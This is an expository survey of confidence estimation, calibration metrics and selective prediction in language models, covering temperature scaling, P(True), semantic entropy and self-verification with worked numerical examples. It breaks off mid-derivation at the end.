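# Confidence estimation and selective prediction in language models: prompting, fine-tuning and preference learning

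## What do confidence, calibration and selective prediction mean?

Confidence estimation gives each of a model's answers a number that estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. Selective prediction uses such numbers to decide which questions to answer and which to decline. Both predate language models. Much of the method for scoring probability forecasts comes from meteorology, where forecasters want to know how often it rains on days when they announced a 70% chance of rain. Research on classifiers that may refuse an unclear input goes back to the 1950s. Language models created new problems for both subjects because they answer questions on almost any topic in the same fluent prose, and a wrong answer often looks much like a right one.

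Confidence here means a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. A model is poorly calibrated if these numbers are too high or too low, for example if only 70% of the answers it gives with 0.9 confidence are correct. It has poor discrimination if the numbers don't separate correct answers from incorrect ones, so that keeping only the confident answers doesn't improve accuracy. A model can have either problem without the other, and fixing calibration may not improve discrimination.

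### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(token k) = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zₖ is the logit of token k, and T is the temperature, a positive number that defaults to 1. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most probable tokens, and near 0 the software almost always picks the top one. At ordinary temperatures, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

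A model therefore assigns a probability to any complete answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a probability of 0.684. This figure is the probability of the exact wording, which differs from the probability that the content is true. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes several obstacles to using it as a measure of confidence. Products shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often correct for length. Probability is also split among different wordings with the same meaning. For example, a model might put almost all of its probability on sentences that name Paris while no single sentence gets more than a few percent. A low probability may also reflect unusual phrasing and have nothing to do with the facts.

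The logits depend on training, which usually runs in stages. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to give high probability to the token that comes next in a very large body of text, by minimizing the negative logarithm of that probability. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimizes the same quantity on a smaller set of example outputs that show the desired behavior. Reinforcement learning needs no example outputs because the model generates its own. A program or another model gives each output a reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more probable.

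*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) applies SFT and reinforcement learning to the same task, which makes the two methods easy to compare. Before attempting a question, the model must decide whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. The researchers sampled five solutions per question from the original model and used the results to label each question "solve" or "delegate". In the simplest SFT version, the model learned to reproduce the label. In the reinforcement learning version, it wrote a rationale and a decision, and received a reward of +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if not. Training compared each reward with the average for a group of outputs to the same question, and a penalty kept the model close to its starting point.

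The difference between these objectives matters for confidence. The logarithmic loss of pretraining depends on the exact probability the model gave to the observed token, and its expected value is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. A reward for correct answers depends only on the output, so a model that writes a correct answer gets the same reward whether it gave that answer a probability of 0.55 or 0.99. Some researchers have since built rewards from scoring rules to address this.

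### Measuring calibration and discrimination

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition of calibration. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value c, answers given with confidence c have probability c of being correct. For example, we expect 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 to be correct. Discrimination depends only on how confidence scores rank the answers. Ideally, one answer has higher confidence than another exactly when it is more likely to be correct. Geng and colleagues make the same distinction using the terms absolute and relative confidence scores.

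No finite set of answers can establish perfect calibration, so researchers estimate the departure from it. The usual estimate is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |accₖ − confₖ|

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers a confidence of 0.9, and four of these are correct, so the accuracy is 0.8 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.6, and two of these are correct, so the accuracy is 0.4 and the gap is 0.2. The model is overconfident in both groups, and more so in the second. Each group holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

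The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1 / N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

In the example, the four correct answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one contributes 0.81. The two correct answers at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones contribute 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, which divided by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.225.

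The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ · tied pairs) / (correct answers × wrong answers)

Six of the ten answers are correct and four are wrong, which gives 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. In 12 pairs, the correct answer has a confidence of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6. Ten pairs are ties, and in the other two the wrong answer has the higher confidence. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71. A perfect ordering would give 1, and random confidence scores would average 0.5.

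A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right six times in ten has an ECE of 0, so it is perfectly calibrated by the most common measure. But its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust, and its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair of answers is tied. The Brier score ranks the two models in the opposite order from ECE, with the constant model at 0.24, slightly worse than the overconfident one at 0.225.

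The reason is that the Brier score is a sum of several terms, and calibration error is only one of them, as Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. For the ten answers, always giving the overall accuracy of 0.6 would score 0.24. The squared calibration gaps add 0.025 to this, and the squared distance of the two groups' accuracies (0.8 and 0.4) from 0.6 subtracts 0.04, which gives 0.225. The model therefore gains more by separating its answers than it loses by overconfidence.

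The same problem appears in real training results. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, a fine-tuned model with four billion parameters chose to solve 82.4% of a set of mathematics questions itself and was able to solve 81.8% of the set. Although these rates nearly match, only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, fewer than if it had chosen to solve everything. The version that the researchers trained by reinforcement learning got 87.8% of its decisions right.

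### Scores that reward an honest number

A forecaster who knows how she will be scored may report a probability she doesn't believe to improve her score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes scoring rules that remove this incentive. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes, and strictly proper if any other report gives her a worse expected score.

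The Brier score passes the test. If an answer is correct with probability p and the report is c, the expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The forecaster cannot change the term p(1 − p), and the remaining term is zero only when c = p. The logarithmic score, which is −log c for a correct answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one, is also strictly proper. It penalizes extreme confidence values much more heavily, since a wrong answer at a confidence of 1 receives an infinite penalty.

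Training a model on the plain distance |c − y|, a plausible alternative, would teach it to exaggerate. When p is 0.7, an honest report of 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.42, while a report of 1 receives 0.30. ECE, another alternative, has a different flaw. A model can bring it to zero by giving its overall accuracy as the confidence for every question.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores under a proper rule are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of cases, because some cases are easier to predict than others. A model that is right 95% of the time and gives 0.95 to every answer has a low Brier score of 0.0475, which is good, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so higher is better, but most recent work treats them as losses, according to *Proper scoring rules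 for estimation* (2025).

### Repairing calibration after training

The image and document classifiers of the 2010s were poorly calibrated even though they were trained, as language models are in pretraining, to minimize a strictly proper loss. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small, older network, with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. The larger network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet. Their explanation is that a large network eventually classifies almost every training example correctly. It can then lower the training loss further only by becoming more confident, and that extra confidence is not justified on new pictures.

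As a remedy, they recommend temperature scaling, which adjusts T in the softmax formula and leaves the trained network unchanged. One takes a set of labelled examples not used in training, finds the single value of T that minimizes the logarithmic loss on them, and divides all later logits by that value. With two options, a temperature of 2 turns odds of 9 to 1 into odds of 3 to 1, so a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75. The option with the largest logit keeps the largest probability, so the answers and the accuracy do not change.

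Using this one number cut the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. It also cut the ECE of a text classifier on 20 News, a collection of news articles, from 8.0% to 4.1%. On Reuters, another news collection, the ECE was already below 1% and rose very slightly. Guo and colleagues also tried methods with many more parameters, but these did no better overall, and some did far worse because they overfitted the small set of examples.

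A temperature can only move probabilities towards or away from an even split. With two options, it cannot lower a confidence of 0.6 below 0.5, though the answers at 0.6 in the ten-answer example were right only 40% of the time. Platt scaling, the older method from which temperature scaling derives, also allows a constant shift, which can correct this. A shift that multiplies all the odds by 4/9 turns 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.6 into 0.4. The ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.20. The AUROC remains 0.71 because the order of the answers does not change.

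Any adjustment that keeps the order of the confidences leaves discrimination unchanged. Temperature scaling fully preserves the order when there are two options, but can change it slightly when there are more. Such adjustments also assume, as Guo and colleagues state, that the examples used for fitting come from the same distribution as the questions that follow, so a correction fitted on trivia questions is not guaranteed to work on questions about law.

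### Answering only some of the questions

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the field much of its present vocabulary. A selective predictor is a pair (f, g). The answerer f produces an answer to every question, and the selector g decides whether to release it (g = 1) or to abstain (g = 0). Coverage is the share of questions for which the selector releases an answer, and risk is the share of released answers that are wrong:

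coverage = (1 / N) · Σᵢ gᵢ

risk = Σᵢ gᵢ(1 − yᵢ) / Σᵢ gᵢ

The usual selector is a threshold on confidence. With a threshold of 0.8, the model in the ten-answer example releases only the five answers at 0.9, for a coverage of 0.5 and a risk of 0.2. Answering everything would give a coverage of 1 and a risk of 0.4. Abstaining halves the error rate among the released answers but also withholds two correct answers.

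*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied this scheme to deep networks and showed how much the results depend on the confidence signal. The paper compared two signals on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using the same image classifier and the same answers for both. One signal was the largest softmax probability. The other was how much the output varied when the network was run many times with random parts switched off. At a coverage of 60%, the released answers were wrong 10% of the time with the softmax signal and more than 20% of the time with the other.

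Geifman and El-Yaniv also gave a way to choose the threshold for a target risk. The procedure sorts a labelled sample by confidence and searches for the threshold that keeps the most answers, using a statistical bound to keep the true risk under the target with a chosen probability. For a classifier that erred on about 6.5% of the pictures in CIFAR-10 (a ten-category relative of CIFAR-100), a target risk of 1% gave a coverage of 79% and an error of 0.92% on new pictures. The guarantee held with a probability of at least 99.9%. The procedure does not require calibrated confidence. They note that an ideal signal only needs to rank the answers coherently, so softmax values can be useful even when they are unreliable as probabilities.

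El-Yaniv and Wiener studied when a learner can guarantee that the answers it releases are never wrong. If it has finitely many candidate rules and one of them is perfect, it can do this by abstaining wherever the rules that fit the data disagree, and its coverage approaches 1 as the data grow. With infinitely many candidates, even ones as simple as straight-line boundaries, some distributions force it to abstain on every input.

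Each threshold gives one pair of coverage and risk, and moving the threshold through all its values traces the risk-coverage curve. The area under this curve summarizes it in one number, where lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) interprets the area as the expected risk when someone picks the desired coverage uniformly at random. For the ten answers, with ties broken at random, the risk stays at 0.2 up to a coverage of one half and then climbs to 0.4, which gives an area of about 0.26. The constant model has a risk of 0.40 at every coverage, so its area is also 0.40. A perfect ordering of six correct and four wrong answers would have an area of about 0.09.

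| Confidence on ten answers, six of them correct | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Area under risk-coverage curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five, 0.6 for five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Same answers, corrected to 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A low risk alone is weak evidence that a model performs well, because the model can lower its risk by answering fewer questions. The risks of different systems are comparable only at equal coverage, which becomes important when a model has been trained to abstain.

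### How confident is confident enough?

The right threshold depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining earns 0. If an answer is correct with probability p, giving it earns on average

p − L(1 − p)

This exceeds 0 when p > L(1 − p), so a model should answer when p > L / (1 + L). If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct answer, the threshold is 0.5. It rises to 0.75 if the penalty is three times the reward, and to 0.9 if it is nine times. If errors carry no penalty, the threshold is 0 and a model should always guess, as a student should in an exam that deducts no marks for wrong answers.

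The rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which describes the best rejection rule for pattern recognition. Later work usually assigns a penalty of 1 to an error and a smaller penalty to abstaining, and the system abstains when the probability of an error exceeds that smaller penalty. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through an abstention penalty of 0.2, which puts the threshold for the probability of being correct at 0.8 and corresponds to L = 4. It also notes that the decision is the same whether this probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so a selector can be optimal without knowing exact probabilities everywhere.

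*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models that write long chains of reasoning. Its scheme gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed r for abstaining. (This is equivalent to the earlier scheme with r = L / (1 + L), because adding L to each of the earlier scores and dividing by 1 + L gives these rewards.) A small network reads the model's internal state at every token and estimates the chance that the finished answer will be correct. Generation stops when the estimate drops below r. On a set of olympiad problems, the small model Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. When the rule stopped 90% of the attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were correct.

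A threshold computed from costs does need calibrated confidence. With L = 1 the threshold is 0.5, so the model in the ten-answer example, whose confidence is never below 0.6, answers everything and scores 6 − 4 = 2 points. Its answers at 0.6 are right only 40% of the time, and withholding them would have raised the score to 4 − 1 = 3. A user with enough labelled answers could instead try several thresholds and keep the best, in which case only the ranking matters. Franc and colleagues prove more generally that the best strategy is to accept the answers whose expected error lies below some threshold, with at most a random choice at the boundary, whether one fixes the cost of abstaining, the highest acceptable risk or the lowest acceptable coverage.

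### Why figures from different papers rarely compare

The formula for ECE leaves several choices open. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while others use bins that each hold the same number of answers. Some researchers average the absolute gaps, and others average the squared gaps and sometimes take the square root of the result. For the ten answers above, the average absolute gap is 0.15, the average squared gap is 0.025, and the square root of that is 0.158.

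Nixon and colleagues observe that wide bins can completely hide calibration errors, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. Suppose three of five answers given 0.9 confidence are right, as are all five answers given 0.7. With ten bins, the two groups fall in separate bins and the ECE is 0.3. With two bins, both groups fall in the upper bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.8, so the ECE is 0.

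Narrow bins cause the opposite problem. If a bin holds five answers from a perfectly calibrated model, all with confidence 0.8, chance alone will make its accuracy differ from 0.8 by about 0.13 on average. ECE therefore tends to be too high on small samples. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) confirms that binned estimates can overstate the true error, and finds that equal-count bins generally do so less than equal-width bins.

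Language models make the problem worse because the confidence they write out tends to bunch at a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, computed the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Ten bins of equal width gave 0.082, ten bins of equal count gave 0.051, and 20 bins of equal width gave 0.102. The highest figure is twice the lowest, though all three were computed from the same answers and confidences.

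Comparisons within one paper are safer, but they can still depend on how the metric is computed. The confidence scales that Dai and Wang tested ranked in the same order for every number of bins they tried. But Nixon and colleagues found that the best recalibration method for image classifiers depended heavily on the version of the metric.

Other scores have variants too. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) defines the Brier score as a squared distance summed over all possible outcomes. With only two outcomes, correct and wrong, this is double the version above, so the ten answers would score 0.45. "AUC" is even less specific, since it means only the area under some curve. Often the curve is the receiver operating characteristic, where higher is better and 0.5 is chance. In *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022), the curve plots calibration error against coverage, so lower is better.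 Geng and colleagues also list the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, where higher is better but chance level depends on the model's accuracy. An AUC of 0.3 could therefore be a respectable result or worse than guessing, depending on the paper's definition.

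## Can a model tell whether its own answer is true?

The confidence estimate that takes the least compute is the probability a model assigned to its own answer. Researchers can also ask the model whether the answer is true, or sample several answers and see whether they agree. None of these methods needs further training, but they differ in how much compute they use and which errors they miss.

### Choosing among listed answers

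Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case because the model spreads its probability over only a few known answers. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested T5, BART and GPT-2. They measured a model's confidence in each option as the probability of its text divided by the total for all the options. These confidences were poorly calibrated. T5 with three billion parameters got 31% of the questions right in one group of tests, with an ECE of 0.231. UnifiedQA, a version of T5 with extra training on question answering, got 77% right with an ECE of 0.095. On a harder test covering many subjects, its accuracy fell to 44% and its ECE rose to 0.222. Most confidences were close to 0 or 1. In one example, the model put almost all of its probability on respiration as the process that produces oxygen and sugar, and almost none on photosynthesis.

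Temperature scaling improved calibration, as it had with image classifiers. For a further fine-tuned version of UnifiedQA, it cut the ECE on the harder test from 0.144 to 0.075. The larger UnifiedQA model was better calibrated than the smaller one, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues saw in image classifiers. On the first group of tests, the version with 11 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.067, compared with 0.095 for the smaller version.

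Two years later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, reported much better calibration for Anthropic models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Their prompt labeled the options (A), (B), (C), etc., and they used the probabilities of the letters instead of the answers' text. The largest models were well calibrated on BIG-bench, a collection of tasks from many contributors, and even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with few-shot prompting (putting a few solved examples before the question). These were pretrained models; a version trained with human feedback looked badly calibrated until the researchers raised its temperature.

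The format explains part of this success. A letter is a single token with no paraphrases, so the model's probability for an answer isn't split across different wordings. When the same models had to write out the chosen option in full, as BIG-bench requires by default, their calibration was worse. The gap between the two papers may also exist because the models differed in size and training, and because Jiang and colleagues computed ECE over all the options while Kadavath and colleagues counted only the most probable one.

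Good calibration on lettered options doesn't show that a model can judge a single answer. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", accuracy dropped sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and putting five or twenty examples in the prompt didn't solve the problem. Their explanation is that an ordinary multiple-choice question only requires the model to compare the options with one another. The model can choose George Washington as the first US president because he is more plausible than Barack Obama or Michael Jackson, without deciding whether he is correct. "None of the above" is right only if every other option is wrong, so the model has to compare each one with the facts.

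Kadavath and colleagues got better results with a simpler format. They showed the model one answer option from an existing test and asked whether it was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident.

### When an answer has no fixed wording

Open questions come without a list of options, so a model's probability is again split among different wordings. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a character who practices for months before a driving exam. The model assigned a probability of 0.04 to "devoted", the listed answer, and 0.94 to "dedicated". To correct for this, they translated each option into German and back to produce paraphrases, then added up the probabilities. This lowered the ECE only slightly, from 0.057 to 0.051. The correction is even harder for open questions, because nobody can list every way of phrasing every possible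 answer.

The second problem is that longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 30 tokens has 0.04. The usual correction is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them, which gives both answers the same score. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this amounts to assuming that uncertainty doesn't depend on length. But it sometimes can. For example, harder programming problems tend to need longer solutions, so a longer solution may be more likely to be wrong.

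Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used output length alone as a confidence signal for eight open models, counting shorter outputs as more confident. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 on mathematics problems with open answers, but only from 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice tests. A confidence score that depends on length may therefore separate correct from incorrect mathematics answers well without measuring anything but length, and Althoubi recommends reporting the result for length alone next to that of any new signal.

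### Asking the model about its own answer

P(True) avoids both problems by turning an open answer into a true-or-false question. First, the model answers as usual. Suppose someone asks it for the capital of Australia and it writes "Sydney". A second prompt then presents this answer for checking, in the format that Kadavath and colleagues used:

```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Proposed Answer: Sydney
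Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The software uses only the probabilities of the next token, so the model doesn't have to write a reply. If A has a probability of 0.12 and B has 0.48, with the rest on other tokens, P(True) is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.48) = 0.2. The wording and length of the original answer no longer directly affect the calculation.

Kadavath and colleagues tested this on trivia, arithmetic, missing words in stories, school mathematics and short Python programs. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was close to 50% for typical answers, so it was poorly calibrated, but it still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Adding 20 examples of graded answers improved calibration more than AUROC. With these examples, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers overall, and the difference grew with model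 size.

Models were worse at checking their own answers than answers written by people. One likely reason is that a model's own wrong answers are ones to which it assigned enough probability to generate them. Consistent with this, models of every size were better at grading answers from smaller models than answers from larger ones.

Kadavath and colleagues got better results when they sampled five answers to the same question, listed them in the prompt as brainstormed ideas, and asked whether a particular one was true. For the Australian question, a list with Canberra three times, Sydney once and Melbourne once would make "Sydney" look less likely. The list helped considerably on tasks with short answers, such as trivia and arithmetic. It helped less on the school mathematics problems and programs, where answers are long and two correct ones may look quite different.

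P(True) can be awkward to read off because some models begin their reply with something other than "True" or "False", so the first token's probabilities are of little use. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, lets the model write its full reply, then finds the last "true" or "false" and uses the probability at that position.

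### Agreement among samples

A model that is unsure tends to give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. The share of sampled answers that agree is therefore another measure of confidence, and it requires no follow-up question. Counting exact matches works for short answers, but full sentences must be compared by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer.

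Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy for this purpose. The method samples several answers and compares them in pairs, using a smaller language model trained to recognize whether one statement follows from another. Two answers go into the same group if each follows from the other in the context of the question. The method then adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy, a standard measure of how widely a distribution is spread:

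SE = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of meaning c. Suppose a model writes ten different sentences about the capital of Australia, of which seven name Canberra, two name Sydney and one names Melbourne. If we treat each sentence as a separate answer with probability 0.1, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30. After grouping by meaning, it is

−(0.7 · ln 0.7 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 + 0.1 · ln 0.1) = 0.80

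If all ten sentences named Canberra, the first figure would still be 2.30, but the semantic entropy would be 0. This example counts samples instead of adding up their probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, found that counting performs about as well, and it works for models whose owners do not reveal token probabilities.

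Semantic entropy isn't a probability and has no fixed upper limit, so it can rank questions by uncertainty, but you can't compute ECE from it. The share of answers in the largest group, 0.7 in the example, can serve as confidence in the usual sense.

The first tests of semantic entropy used OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ten samples contained 3.9 distinct meanings on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, and counting the distinct meanings gave 0.79. Farquhar and colleagues then tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, again with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for P(True). The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and P(True)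 seemed to improve with size, so its disadvantage may be smaller for more capable models.

Long answers need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split the biographies into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim could answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The method then measured the entropy of these answers together with the original claim. It detected false claims better than a version of P(True), although P(True) was slightly better once the system rejected more than a fifth of the claims.

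Sampling takes most of the computation. Ten samples take about ten times as much as one answer, whereas basic P(True) adds only one short prompt. Grouping ten samples can require up to 45 pairwise comparisons, each in both directions, but the comparison model is small and each new answer is compared with only one member of each existing group. The software can also group answers wrongly. In one case, it separated answers that gave a full date from those that gave only the year, which made a correct answer look uncertain.

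Whether agreement is calibrated depends on the model and how it answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of answers in the largest group for models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, but not reliably when they wrote out their reasoning first. Models further trained to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated either.

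Nakkiran and colleagues explain this calibration through the loss that pretraining minimizes. Suppose that when a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, that meaning is correct only 60% of the time. The model could then reduce its loss by shifting some probability away from the most likely meaning in all such cases. Pretraining should find such an easy improvement, provided that the model can predict at the start of its answer how its probability will be divided among the meanings. This is feasible for a short answer but much harder when the answer depends on reasoning that the model hasn't written yet. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that calibration of this kind is equivalent to having no such improvement left. The claim that pretraining finds these improvements rests on weaker proofs and on the experiments.

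### Errors that every sample repeats

If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is 0, the same as if it had named Canberra each time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method targets arbitrary errors, which depend on chance in sampling. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model may give the right variant on one run and a wrong one on the next. But a misconception that the model learned from its training data will usually come out the same every time.

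Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 answers per question and separated the errors that all the samples repeated from the other errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 when the errors varied and 0.46 when they were repeated. The test's design partly explains a score near or below 0.5, since the researchers selected the repeated errors for perfect agreement and even correct answers sometimes vary. P(True) doesn't depend on agreement, so its smaller drop, from 0.76 to 0.63, is more informative.

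In the Qwen and Llama families, varying errors became much rarer as models grew, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so repeated errors made up a growing share of the mistakes. A second model can help, because different models tend to repeat different errors. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had repeated one.

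Questions designed around misconceptions are especially difficult. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy with five samples had an AUROC of just 0.58 on TruthfulQA. Average entropy was low for both correct answers (0.06) and wrong ones (0.12).

Most current models reason at length before answering, and this changes how their errors are distributed. Althoubi ran two sizes of Qwen3, an open model, with reasoning on and off on five tests, sampling eight answers per problem. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. On one mathematics test, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the model with eight billion parameters. Part of this could have come from comparing different problems, since the model makes fewer errors when it reasons. But the effect also appeared in all nine comparisons that Althoubi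 could restrict to problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning.

Agreement was still a strong signal. On the same mathematics test, its AUROC was 0.92 with reasoning on and 0.95 with reasoning off. With reasoning on, most samples were wrong on an average of 14% of problems, down from 37% with it off, so agreement could mislead in far fewer cases.

The probability of the final answer's tokens was less dependable. Althoubi fitted a weighted sum of six signals to predict correctness. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the weight on answer probability was positive with reasoning off and negative with it on, possibly because the chain of reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes it, so a high probability reflects agreement with that reasoning. However, the sign of one weight depends on the other signals in the sum, and the sign did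 not change for the larger model.

Confidence also helped little in choosing among samples. Althoubi held a vote among the eight samples in which more confident answers counted for more, and tried this with 280 combinations of model, test and weighting method. No combination significantly beat a plain majority vote, and the weighted vote picked the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time.

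### Is a second pass worth its cost?

A model may be good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but self-checking is still a poor choice for selective prediction if a signal that needs less compute does better. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, May 2026) compared the two approaches in five small open models, using ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

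Phalod scored the text of every option in two ways, by the average logarithm of its token probabilities and by their sum. Each score picks an answer and gives it a confidence. For self-verification, the model took the answer with the best average score and judged it with a prompt like the one for P(True). The strongest results came from Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters:

| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Average log-likelihood | Self-verification | Summed log-likelihood |
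|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge: AUROC | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 |
| ARC-Challenge: error at 80% coverage | 0.369 | 0.271 | 0.235 |
| ARC-Challenge: error at 50% coverage | 0.362 | 0.121 | 0.148 |
| ARC-Challenge: ECE | 0.166 | 0.239 | 0.155 |
| TruthfulQA: AUROC | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| TruthfulQA: error at 80% coverage | 0.444 | 0.395 | 0.375 |
| TruthfulQA: error at 50% coverage | 0.392 | 0.351 | 0.257 |
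| TruthfulQA: ECE | 0.123 | 0.351 | 0.252 |

Self-verification beat the average score on ARC-Challenge. At 80% coverage, it cut the error from 0.369 to 0.271. With the error kept to at most 10%, the model could answer 46% of the questions using self-verification, compared with 1% using the average score. However, self-verification had a higher ECE, so it improved discrimination but made calibration worse.

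The summed score needs no second pass, and it had the lowest error at 80% coverage on both tests. On ARC-Challenge, this can't be due to better confidence alone, because the summed and average scores sometimes pick different answers. The average score picked the wrong answer to 39.8% of the questions. If a perfect confidence signal withheld a fifth of all the answers, all of them wrong, 19.8 of every 80 remaining answers would still be wrong, a rate of 0.248. The summed score's error rate was lower, at 0.235, so it must have picked more correct answers. Self-verification had the higher AUROC and did better at 50% coverage, which suggests that using it to check the summed score's answers might have worked better than either method alone. Phalod did not test this combination or the letter probabilities that Kadavath and colleagues had found well calibrated.

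On TruthfulQA, the summed score was better at both levels of coverage and had a higher AUROC. This fits the results on repeated errors, since a model that has learned a misconception is likely to judge it true when asked to check. The two tests also differ in other ways, and Phalod doesn't claim to have isolated the cause.

Results for the other models varied widely. Phi-2 and a smaller Qwen model also did better with self-verification than with the average score on ARC-Challenge. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.36 on TruthfulQA, so it tended to rate its wrong answers above its right ones. With the same prompt, an eight-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did no better than chance on either test. But it answered only 28% of the ARC questions correctly, close to guessing, which suggests that a format with no room for reasoning didn't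 suit it. Rewording the prompt to describe the task as an audit raised the smaller Qwen model's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.55 to 0.62.

Multiple-choice tests also put a ceiling on the AUROC that any of these signals can reach, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Althoubi derives the ceiling for a model that knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If its accuracy is a and a random guess is right with probability g, then

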